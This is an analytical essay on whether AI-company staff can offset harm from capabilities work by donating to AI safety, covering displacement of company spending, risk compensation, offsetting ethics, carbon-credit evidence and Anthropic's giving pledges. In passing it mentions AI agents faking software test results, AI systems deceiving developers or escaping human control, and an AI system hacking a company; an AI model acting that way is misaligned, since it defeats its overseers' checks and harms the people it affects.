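*D* × [(1 − *x*) × *v* − *x* × *h*].

At 50% displacement, the donation helps only if a dollar of safety work does more good than a freed dollar does harm. At 80%, the safety dollar has to do more than four times as much good as the freed dollar does harm, and at 95%, more than 19 times as much.

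### Work that companies would have paid for

Displacement might be high, according to an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2026. Safety work has commercial value to a company because faults in its products damage its brand and can lead to lawsuits or new regulation. The essay assumes that a company spends money on safety until another dollar of it brings no more commercial benefit than another dollar spent on capabilities. If a charity then does some of the same work for free, the company gains less from its next safety dollar and does better by moving some of the money to capabilities. In the simplest version of this model, donations for commercially useful safety work achieve almost nothing.

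Much safety work is commercially useful. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *ceselder's shortform* pointed out that customers want AI systems that follow instructions, keep personal information private and don't fake software test results. The commenter thought alignment was probably the biggest obstacle to the commercial use of AI agents.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) found a similar pattern in a mathematical model where one company provides an AI model and several others build products with it. Each product company has a target level of safety and pays only for the part the provider hasn't supplied. Suppose donors took the provider's place and a product company's target was $10 million of safety work. If donors supplied $3 million, the company would spend $7 million and the total would still be $10 million. If they supplied $12 million, the company would spend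 nothing and the total would rise by only $2 million.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of many AI safety donors. Displacement is probably lower for work on those risks, because a company would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe and so has less reason to pay to prevent one. According to the essay, researchers who care about extinction may also do the same work better, for example by refusing a fix that only hides a problem.

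It is less clear what companies would do with the resources a donation frees. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also states in the filing that demand has historically exceeded capacity, so chips one project no longer needs are unlikely to sit idle.

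Some of the freed resources might go back into safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a developer that shares the donor's worries, but feels rushed by competitors, will spend more on safety as it becomes more powerful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, giving every company more resources always made artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, arrive sooner. But it could raise or lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrived, depending on how many companies were competing.

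Another $800,000 will hardly speed up companies that already spend so much on capabilities. The bigger loss is the $800,000 of safety work the donors thought they were adding.

### Work that no company would buy

Displacement should be lower for work with little commercial value. The September essay's examples include ambitious alignment research that may help only with much later systems, ways to check whether countries are following an AI treaty, and policy advocacy. Companies might respond to advocacy by lobbying harder, but the essay argues that this would cost them more than it cost the donors, because the public distrusts technology companies and because the advocates are right. A donor who isn't sure that the advocates are right has less reason to expect that advantage.

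Other charitable funders can also cut back. Suppose an employee gives $50,000 to a research group, and Coefficient Giving reduces its own grant to that group by the same amount. The group is no better off, but Coefficient Giving now has $50,000 for the next project on its list. If that project is nearly as good, the donation loses little of its value. A company that cut its safety funding in the same way might spend the money on something unrelated to safety. The employee has in effect let Coefficient Giving choose the project, so Coefficient Giving's beliefs about AI now matter more than the employee's.

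### How much grants displace other giving

The closest measurements come from ordinary charities. Economists use the term "crowding out" for the drop in private donations that a government grant to a charity causes. This is hard to measure because events such as hurricanes lead both governments and private donors to give more, which can make grants appear to attract donations. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, used statistical methods designed to remove this bias. They studied the 1985 to 2002 tax returns of 8,062 American charities, including food banks, housing groups and employment programs.

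A grant of $1,000 reduced private giving to a charity by $727, because the charity cut its fundraising. It spent $137 less on fundraising and lost $772 in donations as a result, while the grant itself led donors to give about $45 more. Counting the savings on fundraising, the charity ended up with $410 more than it would have had without the grant.

Other estimates vary widely, as Andreoni (2019) describes in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* An early American study put crowding out at about 50%, and a study of more than 13,000 Canadian charities put it close to 100%. In Britain, grants from National Lottery money seem to have attracted other income. The British study compared charities that won a grant with charities that had similar application scores but did not win one. The benefit was clearest for charities with incomes below £1 million a year.

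These results are a reasonable guide to how AI safety charities might behave. Andreoni notes that charity managers usually set a fundraising target for the year and mostly stop fundraising when they reach it, and a research group that receives a large gift might do the same. A small, little-known group might instead use the gift to show other donors that someone takes it seriously. The results are a poor guide to how AI companies behave, because they pay for safety out of revenue and investment rather than donations. The 80% in the example could be far too high or too low.

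### When safer systems encourage more risk

Even if a donation increases the total amount of safety work, developers may respond by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation. For instance, a driver with better brakes might drive faster and lose some or all of the extra safety.

*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through a simple model. People outside an AI company do an amount *S* of safety work. The company then chooses *C*, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

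*P* = *e*^(−*C*/*S*).

The company values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better its staff consider life without the AI than a catastrophe. The company therefore picks the *C* that maximizes

*e*^(−*C*/*S*) × (*C* + *k*).

Raising *C* makes survival more valuable but less likely. These effects balance when 1 − (*C* + *k*)/*S* = 0, so the company chooses *C* = *S* − *k*. (If *S* is smaller than *k*, it doesn't deploy the AI at all.) Substituting this into the formula for *P* gives

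*P* = *e*^(−(1 − *k*/*S*)).

If *k* is zero, the company cancels out any extra safety work by raising *C*, so the chance of survival is always *e*^(−1), or about 37%. If *k* is positive and the company has begun deploying, more safety work makes survival less likely. The table gives some values for *k* = 1. In the last column, the company has nothing to gain from raising *C* above 3.

| Safety work (*S*) | Company's choice of *C* with no limit | Chance of survival with no limit | Chance of survival if *C* stops at 3 |
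|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 74% |
| 20 | 19 | 39% | 86% |

If the company kept *C* at 1, doubling safety work from 2 to 4 would raise the chance of survival from 61% to 78%. Instead the company triples *C*, and the chance falls to 47%.

In this model, safety work backfires when the company's staff prefer life without the AI to a catastrophe and fear of a catastrophe is stopping them from building or deploying more capable AI. That fear no longer stops them once *C* reaches 3 in the last column, so further safety work makes survival more likely. The post compares this to the history of flight. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer.

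The company is better off by its own standards in every row, because it accepts the extra risk in exchange for more capable AI. A donor who shares its hopes for AI might accept that exchange too, but a donor who only wants to prevent a catastrophe would regret paying for the work.

The exact formula matters much less than whether companies are holding back. With a different formula, *P* = 1 − *C*²/*S*, and *k* = 0, the chance of survival stays at two-thirds however much safety work people do. A commenter on the post thought companies weren't holding back, in which case safety work couldn't make them much bolder. The author agreed that companies were showing little restraint at the time but thought this could well change as AI became more powerful and dangerous.

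Evidence from other fields is mixed. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman found that drivers had largely compensated for safer cars by driving more dangerously, but many later studies of risk compensation found little or none. The post concludes that compensation is usually only partial, though it can take years to appear. It advises people to look for work that greatly improves the safety of systems companies were already about to release, but not of more powerful systems they are holding back out of fear.

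### Cautious and reckless companies

Competition gives companies another reason to respond badly. Another essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 argued that technical safety research could increase the total risk if no law required companies to use it. Cautious companies would adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones would ignore them. The reckless companies would then extend their lead, because their more capable systems would attract investment and help build the next generation. Eventually the most advanced AI would belong to a company that took few precautions.

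The essay treats the claim that caution slows a company down as the weakest step in the argument. RLHF is a good counterexample because it is a safety method that also improves products. The argument applies better to expensive safeguards, such as long tests before each release. Even reckless companies have their own reasons to adopt safety methods that improve their products, but donations for those methods are likely to displace money the companies would have spent themselves. Donations for expensive safeguards displace less, but perhaps only cautious companies will use the results.

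Falling behind might also make a cautious company more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game can't show how a real company would behave, but the incentive is similar.

Better safety tests won't necessarily slow the race either. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies deciding when to release AI that might be unsafe. A first-mover advantage can lead both to release too early, though a company may also wait to learn from its rival's release. In this model, more accurate tests don't always reduce the chance of a premature release, and in some cases a rival's release gives a company with good tests more reason to hurry.

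### Findings that change what companies and governments want

Safety research can also change how much companies are willing to spend on safety. Suppose a $1 million grant exposes a serious flaw, and companies respond by spending an extra $500,000 to fix it. Displacement is then −50%, and the grant has produced $1.5 million of safety work.

According to Redwood Research, evidence of a danger may persuade a developer to give up more usefulness for safety, and employees who understand the evidence can press for the measures that reduce risk most. But if the pressure comes from regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, the company has a reason to choose measures that satisfy them, even if those do little for safety. Redwood Research therefore favors safety techniques that outsiders can check and that still work when the company isn't very committed to them.

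Laws could also address the problem of reckless companies, since enforced rules would slow everyone down. The essay about those companies recommends spending more on policy work, even if the money has to come from research. But *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that weak standards can reduce safety if they apply only to companies that adapt a general-purpose AI model for particular uses. Suitable standards for both those companies and the AI model's developer improved safety and performance. Tsoy's model, which represents competition and safety spending differently, didn't produce the backfiring effect.

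Accidents can also change attitudes. According to the September essay, companies saw a much stronger commercial case for safety after an AI system hacked a company in the "Hugging Face incident". The essay suggests that research which prevents small accidents could do some harm, because those accidents might warn governments to act before a larger one. It adds that small accidents might also prompt safety work that prevents the larger ones, which would make the warnings less necessary. A test that publicly reveals a dangerous flaw can provide some of the same warning before anyone gets hurt.

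## Whether a donation can offset harm done at work

A donated dollar does less good when it funds weak projects or research that speeds up AI, or when companies cut their own safety budgets, so an employee has to give more to offset the same harm.

Suppose an employee's work does harm worth *H* dollars. A donation of *D* dollars offsets that harm only if

*D* × *e* ≥ *H*,

where *e* is the average effect of each dollar. If a grant has a probability *p* of helping, in which case each dollar does *b* of good, and otherwise each dollar does *h* of harm, then

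*e* = *p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *h*.

Ruth and Owen's helpful grants did $3 of good per dollar, and their harmful ones did $2 of harm. If we use those values and leave out useless grants, *e* is 5*p* − 2. The table shows how much an employee would need to give to offset $50,000 of harm.

| Chance that the grant helps | Average effect per dollar | Donation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +2.0 | $25,000 |
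| 60% | +1.0 | $50,000 |
| 50% | +0.5 | $100,000 |
| 45% | +0.25 | $200,000 |
| 40% | 0 | No amount is enough |

The donation needed to offset the harm is four times as large when a grant has a 50% chance of helping as when it has an 80% chance. If the chance is below 40%, every extra dollar adds to the harm. Someone who can't tell whether the chance is 45% or 80% doesn't know whether to give $200,000 or $25,000.

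These amounts offset the harm only on average. An employee who puts $25,000 into one grant with an 80% chance of helping still has a 20% chance of doubling the original harm. *Offsetting is more expensive than it's assumed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some donors will want to be confident that they have offset the harm, and that no donation can make them 99% sure if they think the program has more than a 1% chance of doing harm overall. The post suggests looking for safer programs or combining several. If the employee splits $50,000 equally among ten such grants, and the grants succeed or fail independently, the chance of fully offsetting the harm is about 97%. But grants chosen by one person tend to depend on the same beliefs about AI, so they may well fail together.

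### The numbers in the LessWrong discussion

One commenter guessed that employees would have to donate about 100% of their salary to offset the harm done by their work, but expected the figure to vary a great deal from person to person. They thought a unit of safety was probably 20 times as good as a unit of capabilities was bad, but that safety was hard to buy with money. If a donated dollar bought as much safety work as a dollar of salary buys capabilities work, donating 5% of salary would be enough. For the figure to be 100%, a donated dollar would have to buy only about a twentieth as much. The commenter gave no data for either estimate.

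The person who proposed the pledge expected that if capabilities spending is about 1,000 times safety spending, and every employee gave 10% of their pay, the ratio would fall to about 10 to 1. That would be right only if nearly all capabilities spending went on pay, but AI companies also spend heavily on chips and data centers. Suppose pay is a fifth of the total. For every $1,000 spent on capabilities, employees earn $200 and give $20. Safety spending rises from $1 to $21, and the ratio falls to about 48 to 1. To reach 10 to 1, employees would have to give almost half their pay.

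The starting ratio hardly affects this result. Another LessWrong commenter put AI investment at more than $600 billion a year and safety spending at less than $0.2 billion, a ratio of more than 3,000 to 1. The same pledge would lower that ratio to about 49 to 1, because the new donations would be far larger than the existing safety budget.

A 21-fold increase in safety funding would still be an extraordinary change, but a better ratio of spending doesn't mean the harm has been offset. If *e* is negative, the danger grows even as the ratio improves. And *e* would probably fall as the money arrived, since donors would fund the most promising projects first and then have to choose from less promising ones.

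### Whether balancing the harm makes it acceptable

Even if a donation does at least as much good as the work does harm, the work may still be wrong. In *Can we offset immorality?*, Askell (2016) imagines someone who believes eating steak is wrong because it leads farmers to raise more cows in bad conditions. Eating the steak does 10 units of expected harm, while giving $50 to an effective animal charity does 50 units of good. Doing both therefore leaves the world better off than doing neither.

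Skipping the steak and giving the $50 would be better still. Askell replies that an offset is a gift the person wouldn't otherwise make, so they may never do both. Under this definition, the $80,000 that Owen already planned to give his friends' research group could not offset anything.

Askell worries most that the reasoning behind offsetting might excuse any crime at a high enough price. Slate Star Codex's *Ethics Offsets* describes a millionaire who wants to murder a man he dislikes and offers $334,000 to global health charities, 100 times the estimated cost of saving a life. Askell thought people could at best offset trivial wrongs, partly because it would be terrible to live in a society that let people pay for serious ones. She also thought people who get used to offsetting will probably do more harm over their lives.

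Scott Alexander's *Axiology, Morality, Law* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) sets a different limit on offsetting from his earlier *Ethics Offsets*. It suggests that people can offset acts that merely make the world worse, but not acts that break the moral rules a community relies on. He saw nothing wrong with building a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year if its owner prevents 1.1 million tons elsewhere, but he would be uncomfortable with someone who spat in a stranger's face and then paid to prevent other people from spitting.

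By Alexander's standard, an AI engineer can probably offset capabilities work, because few people think there is a moral rule against it. The person who proposed the pledge made a similar point when another commenter compared offsetting to letting people pay for murder. Alexander thought the strongest argument against his view of eating meat was that if activists are trying to make it as shocking as murder, people who eat meat and pay an offset are getting in their way. The same could be true of employees who offset capabilities work while others are trying to make it unacceptable.

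Askell later took a stricter position in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting* (John, Askell and Wilkinson, 2024), which uses the example of Hiroki, who drops a brick above Gemma's foot. If he catches it, he prevents the harm. If it breaks her foot and he pays her hospital bills, he compensates her. If he gives to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, or to UNICEF, he helps other people, but Gemma still has a broken foot. John and colleagues think that only preventing the harm can make the original act permissible.

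They argue that a carbon offset usually doesn't prevent the harm from an emission the way catching a brick before it hits someone would, though it may seem to. Weather is so chaotic that releasing carbon over the Atlantic in May and absorbing the same amount in the Congo in June will lead to different storms decades later, with different victims. They compare a traveler who buys offsets to an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety abroad that saves at least as many people.

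They also argue against allowing any offsets of this kind. Wrongs range from a paper cut to a murder in very small steps. If a large enough gift can offset one wrong, it seems arbitrary to say that no gift can offset another that is very slightly worse, and repeating that step eventually makes murder offsettable. They conclude that rejecting all such offsets is more plausible than accepting either that result or an arbitrary cutoff.

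Alexander's distinction between doing harm and breaking a rule might provide a cutoff that isn't arbitrary. John and colleagues reply to proposals like this that an act with a small chance of killing someone seems less wrong than murder but more wrong than a harmless act, and that the chance can rise continuously. The reply is strong, but people who find carbon offsets obviously acceptable may still prefer an awkward cutoff to rejecting offsets.

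### When the salary depends on the harm

One common argument against offsetting is that a traveler could donate the same amount without flying. John and colleagues mention an exception for someone who can afford to donate only because of the harmful act. They expect such cases to be uncommon and suspect that they are really cases of choosing the lesser evil.

The exception might cover some AI employees. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 at an AI company and could earn $250,000 elsewhere. She could give $40,000 in either job, so a gift of that size does little to justify choosing the AI company. She has a better case if she gives away the whole $150,000 difference, because giving that much in the other job would leave her with only $100,000 before tax.

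*Jay Bailey's Shortform* describes a commitment like this. While considering a job on the safety team of a leading AI company, Bailey told several people close to him that he would donate all the extra pay he received by taking it instead of a lower-paid job. He wanted to protect his judgment from the company's incentives. He presented the pledge as a partial precaution, and it would work even if the donations achieved very little.

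### Risks to everyone and risks to other people

In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity (2021) disagree with the claim that people can never offset harm to strangers. They consider how an action changes each person's risk, given the evidence available at the time. They imagine a lottery in which a draw from a bag will select one person to be harmed. Shaking the bag just before the draw will probably change who is harmed, but it doesn't make anyone more likely to be selected.

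Suppose Meg and Greg each drive a motorboat that leaks a toxin into a river. Meg also runs a machine that removes as much toxin from the river as her boat adds, so people downstream are in no more danger than if she had stayed at home. Greg pollutes one river and cleans another. He has put people on the first river at greater risk, and it isn't clear how helping people on the second could justify that.

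An AI disaster that killed everyone would resemble Meg's river. If an engineer's work raised the chance of such a disaster by one in ten million, and her donation lowered it by the same amount, nobody would be in greater danger. Other harms from AI are more like Greg's two rivers. For example, a translator who loses work to AI gains little from a grant to study whether AI systems deceive their developers.

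John and colleagues think an offset can return everyone's risk to its original level and still not excuse the act. They describe a mercenary who fires bullets into the air above a crowd of civilians, then regrets it and throws them her bulletproof vest. She doesn't know who will be hit or who will get the vest, so each person's risk may be back where it started, yet she has clearly acted wrongly. A defender of offsets could answer that she had no acceptable reason to fire, whereas flying and building software have real benefits.

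Delay is a bigger problem for offsetting harm from AI than for offsetting carbon. Barry and Cullity accept that trees usually absorb carbon some time after a flight releases it. Because carbon stays in the air for more than 1,000 years, a delay of one year leaves only about a thousandth of the harm. On one estimate, a lifetime of emissions shortens other people's lives by about six months in total, and prompt offsetting would cut that to about four hours. An AI safety grant might take three years to produce anything useful, which would be too late to offset any harm if dangerous systems arrive in two.

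### Paying someone else to stop

Barry and Cullity also object to some offsets that leave the total risk unchanged. Suppose a man goes boating and pays his neighbor $100 to cancel an equally polluting trip. The river is no dirtier than it would have been, but they think he still acts wrongly, because he can't take credit for the pollution his neighbor would have caused. For the same reason, they accept offsetting emissions by taking carbon out of the air, but not by paying other people to emit less.

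Berkey (2024), in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, agrees about the boater if nobody has a machine to remove the toxin. In that case, the man is using his neighbor's bad intentions as an excuse for doing something nobody should do. But if the man could have run a machine for the same $100, Berkey doubts that people downstream have much reason to mind which option he chose.

An engineer who pays for a campaign to restrain rival AI companies is like the man who pays his neighbor. Barry and Cullity's view implies that she can't count this as an offset, at least to the extent that it restrains only her rivals. Berkey's view is more favorable to her if she could have offset the risk directly at a similar cost, perhaps by funding alignment research. Funding that research would offset the risk only if its value of *e* is positive.

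In *Demand offsetting*, Paul Christiano (2021) proposes a type of offset that cancels a harm before it occurs. Farmers who treat their hens well would sell the eggs on the ordinary wholesale market and sell a separate certificate for each egg. A person who buys an ordinary egg and a certificate adds one egg to demand and one humane egg to supply, so factory farms have no reason to produce more. If everyone bought certificates, all eggs would be humane. Christiano guessed that each certificate would cost about 50 cents.

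The nearest equivalent for AI might be to pay an equally skilled engineer at another company to do something harmless for a year. This would cost at least that engineer's salary, and it would fail if the company hired a replacement. It would also fail if everyone tried it, because there would soon be nobody left to pay. *Ethics Offsets* raises the same problem with meat-eaters who pay for advertisements promoting vegetarianism. Alexander notes, though, that the advertisements would stop working well before everyone was offsetting this way, and a careful donor would then have to stop counting them as an offset.

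### Harms without a price

At least two critics doubted that a formula could apply to AI. One said that no payment could make up for ending the world. Another said that some harms are impossible or very difficult to express in dollars, and that some ways of helping the world can't make up for some ways of harming it.

If an employee's work and donation both affect the chance of the same disaster, comparing the two changes in probability is enough, and the formula doesn't need a dollar value for the end of the world. One employee among thousands also contributes only part of the risk. The critics have a stronger case when the harms differ. If an engineer's work makes it easier for a government to spy on its citizens, and her donation reduces the chance that an AI system escapes human control, it isn't obvious how much of that reduction would offset the spying.

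The commenter who mentioned the end of the world also argued, more practically, that the true price of an offset may be far higher than its supporters expect. The table shows how easily this could happen. A 10% pledge may feel generous because it matches what charities usually ask for, but that custom is unrelated to the size of *H*.

### Making the same bet twice

One critic said that safety researchers would be making the same bet twice if they donated to safety groups. The critic thought an offset should go to something that would help if that bet was a bad one.

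Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 70% chance that safety research will keep up with AI, in which case her job does only a little harm. Otherwise, safety research mostly speeds AI up, and her job does a lot of harm. She can give $50,000 either to research like her own or to a group campaigning for legal limits on AI.

| | Research keeps up (70%) | Research mostly speeds up AI (30%) | Average |
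|---|---|---|---|
| Her job alone | −$20,000 | −$200,000 | −$74,000 |
| Job and gift to research | +$130,000 | −$250,000 | +$16,000 |
| Job and gift to campaign | +$30,000 | −$50,000 | +$6,000 |

Both gifts offset the harm on average, and the gift to research offsets slightly more. But if the employee's beliefs are wrong, giving to research makes the damage worse, while giving to the campaign cancels three-quarters of it. She should choose research if she cares only about the average, but to make amends to people who think her job is dangerous, she should choose the campaign, because it helps more than research if those people are right.

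With other numbers, the campaign could be useless or harmful in both cases. The objection also depends on the employee's job. Someone who builds products at an AI company and donates to outside alignment research is betting on safety research only through the donation, though both choices may assume that it is possible to build powerful AI safely.

### How well carbon offsets have worked

Carbon offsets show how hard it can be to measure *e* even when the harm is measured in tons. The central problem is additionality, or whether a payment funds some good that would not have happened otherwise. If a farmer would have planted the trees anyway, a traveler who pays for them has not offset any emissions.

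*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) examines the Clean Development Mechanism, the world's largest offset program. It lets polluters in rich countries emit more if they pay for equal reductions in poorer ones. The researchers collected data on 1,346 wind farms built in India between 1992 and 2013, 476 of which had qualified to sell offsets.

Because nobody can observe whether a subsidized wind farm would have been built without the subsidy, Calel and colleagues looked for worse projects that were built without one. In 2011, for example, a developer built a large subsidized wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat. That same year, another developer completed an unsubsidized farm ten miles away with less than a tenth of the capacity, less wind and a longer connection to the grid. If that farm was worth building without a subsidy, the one at Jangi almost certainly was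 too.

Calel and colleagues found 257 subsidized farms that were better in all three ways than an unsubsidized farm built in the same state and year. These farms accounted for 52% of the offsets approved for Indian wind power. This is a minimum, according to LSE's summary of the research, since other subsidized farms might also have been built without subsidies. Handing out the subsidies by lottery would have wasted fewer of them. Calel's team estimates that polluters' use of the wasted offsets added 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to global emissions. The remaining farms could have made up for this only if each of their offsets had prevented more than two tonnes instead of one.

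The problem extends beyond Indian wind farms. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 offset projects with 51 studies of similar work that had not sold offsets. The projects had issued credits for almost a billion tons, about a fifth of all credits issued by then. Probst and colleagues estimate that less than 16% of those credits represented real emission reductions. The last column of the table is 1 divided by the real share.

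| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | Credits needed to offset one ton |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas | 68% | 1.5 |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% | 4 |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% | 6 |
| Supplying cleaner cookstoves | 11% | 9 |
| Wind power and better forest management | No significant reduction found | Unknown |

Earlier research cited by Calel and colleagues complicates even the best result in the table. It showed that factories in China and Russia produced extra HFC-23 because they could earn more by destroying it than by selling the refrigerant they were meant to make.

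AI safety donors can't assume that the 16% figure for carbon credits applies to them. Sellers of credits profit by exaggerating, while many safety groups want their work to succeed for its own sake. But safety donors lack the agreed unit that carbon programs had and the three separate reviews that the Clean Development Mechanism required for each project. A safety grant that only replaces another funder's money has the same additionality problem as a wind farm that would have been built anyway, and nobody is checking for it.

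### Whether donors feel free to do more harm

An offset can also fail because the donor behaves worse after giving, an effect called moral licensing that worried the person who proposed the pledge. If an engineer gives away 10% of her salary and then feels less need to object to a reckless product launch, the harm *H* grows and her donation no longer offsets it.

Psychologists have studied licensing mostly in short experiments. In a well-known 2009 experiment, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin asked people to write a story about themselves using either flattering words, such as "generous", or neutral ones. Those who used the flattering words then offered an average of $1.07 to charity, compared with $2.71 for the others. Blanken and colleagues later tried three times to reproduce results from that research with larger samples and failed each time.

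A 2015 meta-analysis by the same group combined 91 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found a small to moderate effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. That average may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. Kuper and Bott reanalyzed the evidence in 2019 using two methods of correcting for this bias. One reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to roughly zero.

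Moral licensing is therefore a weak reason to reject the pledge. Writing a flattering story, as participants did in the experiments, is also very different from giving away thousands of dollars every year. A large regular payment might remind donors of the harm they are trying to offset, or convince them that they have dealt with it.

Donors may also have a more practical reason to go along with their employer. One commenter on the pledge observed that people who donate to organizations they admire have a motive to keep earning as much as possible and to do whatever the company asks. The commenter preferred a pledge to "burn" most of one's pay by giving it to an ineffective charity. This motive can affect even an employee who doesn't feel licensed to do harm, if she believes that her donations do a lot of good and that she would have less to give if she lost her job.

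## What existing pledges bind in practice

The offset calculations assume that the money arrives and that it pays for work on AI safety. Whether a pledge guarantees either depends on which terms it fixes in advance. These can include the amount, the deadline for transferring the money, the recipient, the purpose, and who can act if the donor breaks the promise.

The table shows how seven real pledges and gifts score on these points. "Partly" means the terms narrow the choice but don't settle it. A purpose scores "No" if any charity would qualify.

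| Pledge or gift | Amount | Date | Recipient | Purpose | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic employees' shares, once in a donor-advised fund | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Yes | No | No | Partly | Not disclosed |
| Elon Musk's gifts to OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
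| OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Giving Pledge | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Giving What We Can's pledge | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |

The pledge on LessWrong would bind donors about as much as Giving What We Can's does. Donors usually decide how much to give before they decide who receives it, and most of these pledges don't specify a recipient.

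### The Anthropic founders' shares

Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that the seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, so their 80% pledge covers about 1.35 billion. The pledged shares were worth $79 billion at the last private price before the listing, $112 billion at the offer price and $131 billion at the first day's close.

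The founders have yet to settle the recipients, amounts or timing of their donations, and Canelakes notes that they can revoke the pledges. They could give to working charities or put the shares in their own private foundations. A founder who used a foundation could reasonably claim to have kept the promise years before any working charity received money. The founders also have to wait up to a year after the November 2026 share offering to sell all their shares, though they may be able to sell some after about six months.

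Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay about the dangers of AI. He argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic effects, and warned of wealth so concentrated that it would "break society". That suggests giving to reduce inequality at least as much as giving to AI safety. The first reported plans are even further from safety research. According to Pollard, the US Treasury secretary said at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings program for children. Such a gift would count toward the 80%.

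The founders would also keep their influence over Anthropic after giving away the shares. Together they control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share, and Sataua notes that a founder can give away 98% of their ordinary stock and still help decide how to cast those votes. A separate trust can appoint most of the board. The pledge therefore changes who gets the proceeds of Anthropic's growth, but the founders can still decide how fast the company grows.

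### Employees' shares and the company's match

Anthropic's employees have gone further toward an irreversible gift. About half of them take part in a program through which they pledge shares to charity and the company adds more. Anthropic gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for one to newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate by TechCrunch, a technology news site, that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion from the company at $95 a share. If both figures are right, about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher rate, because

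23 × (3*s* + 1 − *s*) = 53

when *s*, the share that qualifies, is about 0.65.

Early employees could pledge up to half of their shares with a three-to-one match, while a later version of the program allowed up to a quarter with a one-to-one match. Including the match, someone with $1 million in stock could send $2 million to charity under the first version and $500,000 under the second.

Much of this money is likely to pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at charities that hold a donor's gift until the donor recommends who should receive it. The donor can't take the gift back, and usually gets the tax deduction when the money or stock enters the account. But the law sets no annual minimum for what an account must pay out, so an employee could give $500,000 in 2027 and leave it there for twenty years. For someone who expects dangerous AI systems within five years, that would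 be too late to help.

A delay can also be useful. An engineer who works sixty hours a week may have no time to compare research groups in 2027, and could do more good by waiting until 2028 to choose carefully. Pollard quotes the head of Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, who expects people in AI to give sooner than earlier donors because they can already see the technology's effects. His company has a stake in that prediction, and most employees can't yet move the bulk of their shares, so it's too early to say whether he is right.

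### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic made the third commitment itself. In Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. Canelakes reports that it has since contributed 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The board may add another 2% of the company each time Anthropic's value rises 50% above a set baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offer price of $83, so the first increase could come at about $124.50 a share. If the board then added the full 2%, the fund would have 7% of a company worth half as much again, and its value would have grown by a factor of

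(7 × 1.5) ÷ 5 = 2.1.

The amount is clear, but the fund could spend it in many ways, including large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Anthropic's main example is helping workers who lose out because of AI. It chose a wholly owned limited liability company over an ordinary charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. It hasn't published a timetable for payments, and it has promised more detail about how it will govern the fund.

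The announcement describes safety research as work Anthropic already pays for internally because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. This is consistent with the argument that companies will fund useful safety work anyway, and it implies that the fund is meant mainly for other things. The fund can't spend its Anthropic shares on lobbying or political giving, which excludes one kind of safety work. A campaign for limits on AI companies is among the projects companies are least likely to fund themselves, and this money can't support it to the extent that it involves lobbying. Anthropic does fund some advocacy separately, including $40 million in 2026 for Public First Action, which argues for AI safeguards.

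The fund is supposed to serve Anthropic's mission, but the mission is broad. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's public benefit purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Since developing advanced AI is part of that purpose, a grant that sped up AI capabilities could fit it.

None of the three commitments reserves any money for AI safety in the terms made public so far. According to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic puts their total at roughly 20% of its shares. That could become the largest source of money the safety field has ever had, or almost none of it could go to safety, and either result would be compatible with every promise. The vagueness is partly defensible, because Anthropic never said that this was safety money,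 and its founders may think that global health or help for displaced workers does more good.

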